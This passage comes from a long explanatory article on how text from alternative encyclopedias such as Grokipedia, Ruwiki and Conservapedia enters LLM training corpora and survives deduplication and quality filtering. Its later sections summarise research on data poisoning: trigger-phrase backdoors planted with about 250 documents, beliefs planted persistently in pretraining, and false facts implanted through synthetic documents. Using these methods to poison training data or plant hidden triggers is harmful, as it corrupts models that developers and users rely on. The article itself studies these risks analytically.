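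An outlet that blocks crawlers may still supply its text to some developers. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* had licensing agreements with OpenAI and let its crawlers in while barring others. Blocking a crawler also does not remove pages that Common Crawl has already saved. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that the company Hugging Face selected from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that sites had since closed to Common Crawl.

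The researchers also compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger English corpus from which Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu. The share of tokens from outlets rated highly factual fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from strongly partisan sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8% for right-wing sources and from 18.9% to 22.4% for left-wing ones.

Those partisan shares are too large to be shares of all the text in a general web corpus. They are probably shares of the text from sites that had a political rating, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not say so and their other figures don't make it clear. Using the Twitter data, they found that partisan sites' share had risen from 27.7% to 31.0%, an increase of about 12%, but their discussion section gives increases of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones. All the figures suggest an increase in partisan text, but its size is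 uncertain. The researchers do not claim that blocking caused the increase.

Unlike many news publishers, Wikipedia has not withdrawn from web crawls. In Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, only the blogging service Blogspot had more pages than Wikipedia. So there is little reason to think that the blocking of crawlers has put alternative encyclopedias ahead of Wikipedia in training data. Blocking by news publishers could still affect the balance on a disputed subject, because a slanted article may remain in the data while the news reports that contradict it are missing.

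### Copies that bypass the website

A developer can get a whole wiki without crawling it by downloading an archive copy, called a dump. The volunteer group WikiTeam makes dumps of wikis that run on MediaWiki, the software used by Wikipedia, its forks, Conservapedia and RationalWiki. A full dump includes articles that a crawler may miss because no page links to them.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including WikiTeam's dumps. In September 2024, the team took about 330,000 wikis from the dumps whose records showed a suitable licence. They filtered the full corpus and trained two models on the result, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

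RationalWiki and Infogalactic could both pass the licence test if WikiTeam archived them with the correct licence information. RationalWiki has an open Creative Commons licence, and Infogalactic took its articles from Wikipedia under one. Conservapedia's home-made terms match none of the accepted licences. The paper does not name the individual wikis, so it does not show which of these sites are in the corpus.

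Kandpal and colleagues chose this test to respect copyright, not to measure accuracy, so an openly licensed wiki full of errors can pass. The team also searched 52 Common Crawl collections for web pages with a Creative Commons notice. Such a notice may cover only one photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. Grokipedia would fail that check because only some of its articles have the notice. The team also avoided text written by language models because it is unclear who can license it.

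Grokipedia articles can also enter training data through datasets that researchers publish. For *What did Elon change?*, researchers copied 883,858 articles and posted them in a structured format on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. They worked from a list of article addresses that had appeared online on Grokipedia's launch day, and sent many requests at once through a proxy server.

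The file is convenient for training because developers can download it without visiting Grokipedia. The site's robots.txt rules therefore don't apply, although xAI's legal terms still may. The file contains the articles as they were in October 2025, including any errors Grok has since corrected.

Text from these encyclopedias also spreads in excerpts. Bloggers paste in paragraphs, forum users quote articles to win arguments, and journalists reproduce sentences to criticise them. A crawler saves this text under the address of the blog, forum or newspaper. Counting the pages from grokipedia.com in a corpus will therefore miss Grokipedia text quoted elsewhere, and removing the site will leave that text in place.

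### How much of their text is in known corpora

The most detailed public figures on individual websites in training data are for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google made it from Common Crawl's April 2019 collection and used it to train its T5 model, and Meta later used it for LLaMA. The English version has about 156 billion tokens. Jesse Dodge and other researchers at the Allen Institute for AI re-created the corpus and gave The Washington Post a list of its 15.7 million web domains. The Post's reporters merged the mobile and language versions of each site, then ranked the sites by number of tokens.

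Wikipedia came second, behind Google's database of patents. The Russian state broadcaster RT was 65th, the far-right American news site Breitbart was 159th, and VDARE, an anti-immigration site associated with white supremacy, was 993rd. NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, gave all three low trust ratings. These ranks come from a 2019 corpus and may be very different in newer ones, but they show that a lot of text from partisan and state-run sites got through Google's filters.

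A website can rank high in the corpus and still make up a small share of it. Tietze (2023), in *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset*, listed results from a search tool that the Post published with its article. The Post's own website ranked 11th with 55 million tokens, or 0.04% of the corpus, so RT, which ranked lower, must have had a smaller share. Much further down the list, the programmer Simon Willison's blog ranked 106,649th with 189,767 tokens, as Willison (2023) noted in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*.

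The Post's article does not give ranks for Conservapedia, Infogalactic or RationalWiki, all of which were online in April 2019. Anyone could have looked them up in the tool, but no one appears to have published the results. Ruwiki and Grokipedia opened too late to be in C4.

Common Crawl publishes page counts for the 500 domains with the most pages in its December 2025 crawl. Conservapedia, Infogalactic, RationalWiki, Ruwiki and Grokipedia are not among the listed domains with more than 93,500 pages, so each had at most 93,500 pages in that crawl.

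| Domain | Size of the encyclopedia | Pages in the December 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|
| wikipedia.org, all languages | More than 7 million articles in English alone | 4,326,288 |
| baidu.com, all services | More than 25 million entries in Baidu Baike | 117,802 |
| infogalactic.com | More than 5 million articles | Fewer than 93,500 |
| ruwiki.ru | About 1.9 million articles | Fewer than 93,500 |
| grokipedia.com | 885,279 articles at launch | Fewer than 93,500 |
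| conservapedia.com | About 59,300 articles | Fewer than 93,500 |
| rationalwiki.org | More than 8,000 articles | Fewer than 93,500 |

Even if every page the crawl saved from baidu.com were a Baidu Baike entry, the crawl would have less than half a percent of the encyclopedia. A company that wants the rest has to crawl the site itself or get a copy elsewhere. The crawl also has less than 2% of Infogalactic and less than 5% of Ruwiki. It could have all of Conservapedia and RationalWiki, because it saved more pages from each site than the site has articles.

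Page counts for forks also overstate how much slanted text a corpus contains. In the 2023 data that Trokhymovych and colleagues analysed, Ruwiki's editors had changed 1.75% of all articles and made political changes to only about 0.7%. If the crawl had 93,500 Ruwiki pages and they were typical of the site, about 1,600 would contain changes by Ruwiki's editors and about 650 would contain political changes. The true proportion could be higher, because the changed articles are popular and crawlers favour pages with many links.

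With a few assumptions, it is possible to estimate a site's share of a corpus:

share = (number of pages × average tokens per page) / tokens in the corpus

Suppose that Conservapedia had as many articles in April 2019 as it has now, that each averaged 1,000 tokens, and that C4 included them all. The site would account for 59.3 million of C4's 156 billion tokens, or 0.038%. It would rank about 11th among the sites in C4, slightly ahead of The Washington Post's. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because a single crawl usually saves only part of a site and Google then discarded many pages. If one article in ten remained, the share would be 0.0038%, or about one token in every 26,000.

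Newer corpora can be much larger. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. If the articles in the Grokipedia file on Hugging Face averaged 3,000 tokens, the file would have about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.013% of a corpus at the top of that range. It would also have about 45 times as much text as all of Conservapedia.

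## What data cleaning removes and what it lets through

Crawlers save a lot of material that is useless for training, such as menus, adverts, keyword lists and duplicate pages. Developers run software that discards this material in stages. An altered encyclopedia article reaches the corpus only if it passes every stage, but most of the tests check its form rather than its content.

FineWeb has one of the best-documented public data-cleaning pipelines. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 Common Crawl collections into 15 trillion tokens of English text. To decide whether to keep a step, they trained small models on data processed with and without it and compared scores on eight tests of common sense and general knowledge. None of the eight measures political balance, so a step that removed slanted text would have stayed only if it also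 raised those scores.

Suppose a developer ran the same steps on a newer crawl that included Grokipedia's article on Keir Starmer, including the criticism that Grok added to the article's introduction. No one appears to have published such a test with a real article from an alternative encyclopedia, so the outcomes here are inferences from the published rules.

### Address, language and layout

The software first extracts the article's text from the web page's code, leaving out menus and similar clutter. This step may also remove a licence notice at the foot of the page. FineWeb stores each page's address and crawl date with the text, but doesn't record whether the text came from an earlier work.

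| Test | What the software discards | The Starmer article |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Sites on a blocklist of adult material | Passes |
| Language | Pages that score below 0.65 for English | Passes |
| Length and repetition | Pages with an unsuitable number of words, few common words or a lot of repetition | Passes |
| Web clutter | Lines about JavaScript or cookies, and whole pages with placeholder text or a curly bracket | Probably passes |
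| Layout | Pages where no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation, at least 67% of lines have fewer than 30 characters, or repeated lines hold at least 10% of the characters | Passes |

The address test is the only one that depends on who published a page, and it blocks only adult sites. A developer could add an encyclopedia to the blocklist, but that would be a deliberate decision about the source rather than routine cleaning.

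Filters that keep only English text remove Ruwiki, Qiuwen Baike and Baidu Baike. Text from these encyclopedias can enter only Russian, Chinese or multilingual corpora, which developers clean separately.

The layout rules are more likely to remove a harmless article than a slanted one. A list of an actor's films has many short lines without full stops, and an article on algebra may contain curly brackets in the code for its formulas. A political biography written in full paragraphs has neither problem. Grokipedia's article on Bill Adair explained the same rating scale eight times, but it would break the rule on repeated lines only if whole lines recurred. Penedo and colleagues give the limit for repeated lines as 10% in their main text and 1% in an appendix, but ordinary prose should pass under either limit.

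### Near-duplicate pages

The software also looks for pages that are nearly identical. It measures the overlap between two pages as a fraction, *s*, which is the number of five-word sequences that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on at least one. Identical pages have an *s* of 1.

Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long, so FineWeb uses MinHash, which compares short summaries of the pages. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into an apparently random number, and the software keeps the smallest number from each page. Every distinct sequence across two pages is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. The numbers kept from the two pages match only if both pages contain that sequence, so the probability of a match is *s*, the share of distinct sequences that appear on both pages.

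The software repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the results into 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The probability that a particular group agrees is *s*⁸, and the probability that all 14 groups fail to agree is (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This gives:

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

If *s* is 0.75, for example, *s*⁸ is about 0.10, so each group has a 90% chance of failing to match. All 14 groups fail about 23% of the time, so the pages match about 77% of the time. The following table applies the formula to a 1,000-word article that a fork's editors have changed.

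| Change to the article | *s* | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 111 words added | 0.9 | 99.96% |
| 333 words added | 0.75 | 77% |
| One word in 20 replaced, evenly spaced | 0.6 | 21% |
| 1,000 words added | 0.5 | 5% |

Replacing one word changes up to five sequences, so scattered changes lower *s* quickly. But replacing ten words in a 1,000-word article still leaves *s* at about 0.9. Ruwiki's editors often changed only a few words, such as the country in which a lake lies. In a Russian corpus, deduplication with FineWeb's settings would usually merge those articles with Wikipedia's.

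Merging duplicates can leave the altered version in the data. FineWeb keeps one page at random from each set of duplicates. If a set contains only Wikipedia's page and a fork's, the fork's page has an even chance of being kept. If eight other sites also have faithful copies, its chance is one in ten. A fork's page and Wikipedia's current page can end up in the same set even if they don't match each other, as long as both match an old copy on a third site.

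Deduplication removes much of the text a fork copied from Wikipedia but usually keeps the articles its editors heavily rewrote, so altered text makes up a larger share of what remains. Some of the remaining articles will have no political changes. Infogalactic, for example, copied Wikipedia in 2016, and Wikipedia's editors have since revised many of the articles so much that the two versions may no longer match.

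The Starmer article would probably survive deduplication if Grok had rewritten most of it, but values of *s* for Grokipedia's articles do not appear to have been published. The embedding similarities in *What did Elon change?* cannot be used in the formula, because a close paraphrase can have an embedding similarity near 1 and an *s* near 0. Deduplication would merge word-for-word copies, such as Grokipedia's article on the Mejia power station, with Wikipedia's versions.

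FineWeb deduplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, so an article that Common Crawl saved in 40 crawls can appear 40 times. If a crawl contains duplicates of the article, the software chooses at random which one to keep, and it chooses separately for each crawl. A page that has been online for many years, as many of Conservapedia's have, can build up more copies than a recent one, unless the developer gives repeated copies less weight.

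Penedo and colleagues first tried deduplicating all 96 crawls together. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls, but models trained on the result did little better than models trained on text that still had duplicates. In a 2013 crawl, the pages the researchers kept had more adverts and keyword lists than the pages they removed. Useful pages tend to stay online and recur in later crawls, so removing every repeat left fewer of them. Deduplicating each crawl separately kept 20 trillion tokens instead of four trillion and produced better models.

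The Allen Institute for AI also removed duplicate paragraphs from Dolma, its open corpus. This could strip a fork's article of the paragraphs it shares with Wikipedia and leave only the ones the fork's editors changed.

### How quality classifiers score a page

Many developers then run a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page, and keep the pages with the highest scores. The classifier's standard of quality depends on the examples they use to train it.

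OpenAI trained the filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to distinguish reference text (Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended) from a random sample of Common Crawl. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. Their version classified text correctly 91.7% of the time.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that a perfect classifier of this type would assign:

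score = *r* / (*r* + *w*)

Here *r* is the probability of finding the page's text in the reference set, and *w* is the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. If the text is nine times as likely in the reference set, the score is 0.9. The formula does not measure whether the text is true. An altered copy of a Wikipedia article is likely to score well because Wikipedia is part of the reference set.

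Gururangan and colleagues measured what affected the quality-filter scores of 10,000 opinion articles from American high school newspapers. With other features held constant, doubling an article's length added about nine percentage points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five. Articles about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points higher than articles about food. An encyclopedia's biography of a politician is usually long, impersonal and about politics, whichever side its editors favour.

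To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings and kept only the FineWeb pages that scored at least 3. According to Hugging Face, this removed 92% of FineWeb. The instructions to Llama 3 gave points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but did not mention accuracy.

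The classifier gives high scores to many pages on history, culture and politics, but the Starmer article might not reach a score of 3. The instructions favoured text simple enough for schoolchildren, and Grokipedia's articles tend to be long and hard to read. The classifier also processes at most 512 tokens (about 380 words) at a time, so a false claim far down a long article may not affect the score.

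*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used different examples of good text for a corpus called DCLM: a set of instructions and answers written by language models, and popular answers from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. The researchers kept the top 10% of pages. A model trained on these pages scored 41.0 on a combined scale for 22 tests, compared with 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia.

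*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that DCLM's examples are mostly questions and answers, not encyclopedic prose. A classifier trained on them may therefore favor encyclopedias less than GPT-3's filter did. But Li and colleagues did not choose their examples for accuracy either. They selected the Reddit answers by users' votes, which may reward accuracy on some subjects and popular opinion on others.

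In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) directly tested how encyclopedic style affects the scores of three newer classifiers. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the two other classifiers, both from Nvidia, gave larger increases. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

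About 6% of the rewritten pages (about 7% according to the paper's abstract) passed FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 after originally scoring 2 or less. The language model may have made some pages better, for example by removing clutter, so style may not explain the entire increase. The result still suggests that a claim from a partisan blog is more likely to pass the filter after Grok has turned it into an encyclopedia article.

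### Whether the scores follow accuracy

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to reliable news. They scored about 9,900 articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets it rates poorly. The two groups' scores had almost the same distribution. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 8.5% of the time.

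A large difference would have been hard to miss in more than 17,000 articles. However, the ratings apply to outlets, not single articles, and an unreliable outlet also publishes accurate stories. The filter is six years old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of this test with the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu or DCLM.

Later experiments support the view that these classifiers mainly measure style and subject. Nait Saada and colleagues reasoned that if one set of text is truly better than another, a model trained on the better set should predict even the worse text more successfully than a model trained on the worse text. They found this effect when they compared clean text with deliberately corrupted text, but not when they compared pages with high and low classifier scores. Selecting pages by score still improved their models' test results, so the classifiers are useful for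 their intended purpose.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as predicted usefulness for pretraining. It uses ten open classifiers, six for quality and four for topic, none of which tests whether a text is accurate.

A newer classifier does try to judge accuracy. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini pairs of excerpts from educational web pages and asked which was more accurate, considering correctness, precision, consistency and unsupported claims. They then trained a smaller model to reproduce these judgements by scoring single pages for accuracy, and to score five other qualities as well. Averaged over all six qualities, the smaller model agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on about 92% of new pairs.

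The researchers scored 322 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. The original FineWeb-Edu score had correlations of 0.04 to 0.33 with the six new scores, so it is at most weakly related to judged accuracy in this collection. But every document had already passed the FineWeb-Edu threshold, which narrows the range of scores and tends to weaken correlations.

When the researchers kept only documents above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, 16% remained. A small model trained with these documents averaged 39.0% on nine tests, compared with 38.1% for a model trained with ordinary FineWeb-Edu. The researchers trained each model once and selected documents for all three qualities together, so the results don't show that accuracy caused the small gain.

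This approach might catch a crude error in an encyclopedia article but is less likely to catch a political slant made up of true statements. For example, a biography that leaves out the reason for a sanction can still look precise and consistent. GPT-4.1 mini judged excerpts of at most 512 tokens without looking anything up, and the published tests measured agreement with its judgements, not with those of human fact-checkers.

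Cleaned corpora still contain false claims. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated that 46,000 documents in Dolma support the false claim that vaccines cause autism, or 31% of the documents it counted on the subject. For C4, it estimated about 700 documents, or 44%. These are not counts of encyclopedia articles, but an encyclopedia that made the same claim would go through the same kind of filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reproduced several cleaning pipelines and likewise concluded that they do not separate defective text from sound text of the same kind.

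Political text from both the left and the right also gets through cleaning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified 3.1% of the documents in RefinedWeb, another cleaned web corpus, as left-leaning and 1.4% as right-leaning. In Dolma 3, the figures were 3.8% and 2.2%. The paper does not report these figures for the uncleaned web, so it is unclear whether cleaning changed the balance.

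### Commercial pipelines

Companies that sell access to their models may clean their data very differently. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that even the developers of models that anyone can download, such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma, described their training data only roughly or not at all. Meta said it used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3, and Microsoft said it filtered web pages by "educational level" for Phi-3. According to Hugging Face, neither company released its classifiers or the filtered text.

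Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell which sites a company blocks, whether it checks facts, or which copy it keeps when Wikipedia and a fork have nearly the same page. The choice of copy matters less if the company also adds Wikipedia's articles directly from a download, as many developers have done. Penedo and colleagues suggest this because Wikipedia's text may be better formatted there than in FineWeb. But Li and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia, books and other selected sources helped models trained on lightly filtered web text and slightly hurt those trained on DCLM, which is more heavily filtered. A developer who therefore used only filtered web pages could, by chance, keep a fork's version of an article and discard Wikipedia's.

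## When a small share of text changes what a model says

A model that trains on sources that disagree learns a mixture of their claims, whichever of them is right. A simplified formula describes the mixture:

P(claim | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(claim | source)

P(claim | prompt) is the probability that the model follows a given prompt with a given claim. P(source | prompt) is the probability that a text with that opening comes from a particular source, such as Wikipedia or Ruwiki. P(claim | source) is the probability that this source then makes the claim. The symbol Σ means adding up the products for all the sources.

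Suppose that 10,000 pages in a corpus discuss the war in Ukraine and that ten of them come from a slanted encyclopedia. To keep the sums simple, assume that the slanted pages always make a certain claim about the war and the other pages never do. A neutrally worded prompt gives every page the same weight, so the calculation is:

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001

The model would make the claim about once in 1,000 answers. Now suppose that only five pages mention Zburevsky Kut, the lake in the Dnipro delta that Ruwiki's editors moved to Russia, and that two of the five put it there:

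0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

The encyclopedia supplied fewer pages about the lake than about the war, but its influence on the answer is 400 times as large.

The wording of the prompt matters because it is a clue to where a text comes from. For example, the Russian government calls the war a "special military operation". If that phrase is 100 times as common on the slanted pages as on the others, a prompt containing it gives each slanted page 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. The slanted source's share on the war becomes (10 × 100) / (10 × 100 + 9,990), or about 9%. Developers can alter the same term of the formula by labelling training pages with their source.

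| Subject | Slanted pages | Chance of the claim, neutral prompt | Chance of the claim, prompt in the source's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war | 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| The lake | 2 of 5 | 40% | 99% |

The formula is an approximation. A model does not store its sources separately, and it also learns from pages on related subjects. Thousands of articles that place the rest of the Kherson region in Ukraine make the model more likely to place the lake there too. A model may also retain almost nothing from five pages that each appeared once in its training data, in which case its answer will be closer to a guess than to a 40:60 mixture.

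The chatbot's settings and post-training also affect the answer. If the software always picks the most probable continuation, a claim with a probability of 40% may never appear. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, the claim will appear in about 40% of answers. Post-training can change the probabilities again.

### How much text it takes

Most experiments on how much text it takes to change what a model says come from security research. In these "poisoning" experiments, researchers plant false or harmful text in training data to find out how much an attacker would need. People who write alternative encyclopedias usually have other motives, but a model is trained the same way on sincere text as on planted text.

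One of the smallest amounts of text reported to make a model spread false claims comes from a medical study. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a public training corpus. According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, misinformation in as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The most popular open benchmarks did not detect the problem.

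A share of 0.001% is one token in 100,000, and Conservapedia could plausibly exceed that in a corpus as small as C4. But the cases differ because the misinformation was all about medicine, while Conservapedia's text is spread over many subjects. If 1% of a corpus concerned medicine, 0.001% of the whole corpus would be 0.1% of the medical text, and a much larger share of the text on any one treatment. The formula suggests that a source's share of the text on a subject matters more than its share of the corpus.

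*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changed beliefs outlast post-training. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on 100 billion tokens. In the poisoned versions, 0.1% of the text favoured one side of 100 comparisons. Half of the comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. In the other half, the text favoured a false answer, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest.

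The researchers then post-trained the models as helpful and harmless chatbots and asked them new questions about the same comparisons. The poisoned models still preferred the planted answer more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California. Ordinary post-training did not remove the planted errors, though it was not designed to correct these particular ones.

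The researchers planted conversations between a user and an assistant, and they tested the models in the same format. Encyclopedia articles look less like a chatbot's answers, so the same amount of encyclopedia text might have less effect. The researchers also planted a lot of text for each comparison, about a million tokens if they divided it evenly.

Other experiments have produced a different kind of effect with much less text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. This took 250 planted documents at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Planting 100 documents was not enough. For the largest models, the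 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This does not mean that 250 encyclopedia pages could change a model's account of a war. Researchers choose triggers that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so almost nothing else in the corpus competes with the planted documents. In the formula, P(source | prompt) is close to 1 for those documents however much clean text the corpus contains. A claim about a war competes with thousands of other pages, and its share falls as developers add more of them.

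Zhang and colleagues also tested a trigger that made models produce gibberish. The effect survived post-training when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. They did not test changed beliefs below 0.1%, so the 0.001% figure should not be applied to beliefs. Souly and colleagues, however, trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

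Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, give a clearer idea of how much text it takes to make a model accept a single false claim. They had a language model write varied documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, in which the claim was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that had already been through post-training, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Models typically began to accept a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 of these documents, or one to five million tokens at about 500 tokens per document.

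For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a larger set, as long as the total amount of training stayed the same. Repetition worked less well for obvious falsehoods, and the model's agreement with one of them fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones. Variety also affected how widely the model applied a claim. After training on paraphrases of a single text, the model answered direct questions well but was less likely to use the claim in related reasoning.

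These figures suggest that one slanted article would rarely change a model's answer on a well-covered subject. If a 2,000-token article remained in 40 crawls after cleaning, the copies would total 80,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the lower figure, and would all repeat the same text.

Ruwiki's edits come closer to the amount of repetition in these experiments, because its editors reassigned places in occupied Ukraine to Russia in about 7,400 articles. But a typical article about a village or a lake mentions its region in passing, whereas the documents in the experiment were written to reinforce the claim and made up half the text in a short final stage of training. In a pretraining corpus, Ruwiki's articles would be a tiny fraction of the text, and many other pages would contradict them by placing the same regions in Ukraine.

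### Which false claims take hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, usually one per model, and sorted them by how well they fit what the model had already learned.

| Type of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold |
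| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly took hold |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often accepted, but gave way under scrutiny |

The researchers also tested whether models would use a false claim in other tasks as well as repeat it. They asked one model, which had learned the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained this way usually used the false claim in such tasks, unless it was obviously false.

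Most of the implanted facts also persisted when the models were challenged directly. The researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false claim over four turns. The trained models mostly kept to the claim, and some tried to persuade the second model of it. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions often abandoned it.

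Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, the only model tested for this. In one answer it described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F. Training on obvious falsehoods had a less stable effect. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to find errors in a text.

The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers while it processes a statement. The probes distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but they missed all of the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five earlier ones. When a probe detects a difference, it may be responding to the style of the generated documents, which used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

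Many errors in alternative encyclopedias resemble the plausible facts in this experiment. For example, Grokipedia's false statement that the singer Feist's father died in May 2021 conflicts with nothing else a model is likely to have learned. With enough exposure, a model is therefore more likely to absorb that date than Conservapedia's arguments against evolution, which conflict with a great deal of biology. The experiment is weaker evidence about slant, because it tested isolated facts and not values or connected sets of political beliefs, and an article that shifts emphasis without stating anything false has no single claim to test.

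An encyclopedia's authoritative appearance may add little to its effect on models trained on it. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their training documents to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and the models learned the claims roughly as well in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the documents' effect on some tests.

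The apparent source matters more when a model reads conflicting texts in its prompt, such as when a chatbot searches the web. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 openly available models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference.

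A model's belief in a claim is also weaker when the claim appears only in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to close this gap. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part.

On simple questions, the original model treated a new fact in its prompt as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, in 9% of answers. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But when a user questioned the answer and cited authoritative sources against it, these models abandoned the fact more often than models trained on 10,000 documents about that one fact. A chatbot may therefore be easier to correct when a false claim comes from a page it has just opened than when it learned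 the claim in training.

### Whether larger models favour well-supported claims

A larger model might resist a minority claim better than a small one because it has learned more of the surrounding facts that would contradict the claim. If so, slanted encyclopedias should have less influence as models grow.

There is good evidence for part of this argument, that a false claim is harder to train into a model when it contradicts what the model has already learned. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the probability a model gave to a false claim before it was trained on the claim predicted fairly well how well the claim would take hold, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most of their tests.

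Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether pretraining itself favours correct answers. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared in the corpus once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured this share:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers)

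A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it modestly favored correct answers. When every wrong solution to a type of problem followed the same false rule, it scored 48.8%, so it did not favor correct answers. An exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, for which the model scored 55.6%.

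The model's preference then depended on the share of solutions that followed the false rule. When 60% did, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred it in 90%. When the errors were random instead, a correct answer that made up only 20% of the solutions still received 36% of the probability, more than its frequency alone would have given it.

Krestnikov also altered paragraphs from the English Wikipedia by consistently replacing names, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

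The 32 errors that Bill Adair found in Grokipedia's article about him follow no obvious pattern, so they resemble the random errors in the experiment. Ruwiki's editors, by contrast, applied one rule in thousands of places. The experiment suggests that only the greater number of pages contradicting a change like that would do much to filter it out during pretraining.

In Krestnikov's experiments, once models were large enough to show any preference, making them larger did not help. Between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the score stayed between 54% and 57% for random errors and close to 50% for the consistent false rule. These models are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, about which Krestnikov makes no claims.

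Experiments also have not shown that larger models resist false text better. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models accepted them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster from small amounts of harmful data. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern by size when they tested for changed beliefs.

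A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, whether or not it is true. But Slocum and Bowen and their colleagues trained models on the false text after pretraining, and in concentrated form. Larger models are usually also pretrained on a greater amount of accurate text about the same subject, which lowers the slanted source's share. That protection depends on what else the developers collected, and it is weakest on subjects that few other sources cover.

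## Models trained directly on rival encyclopedias

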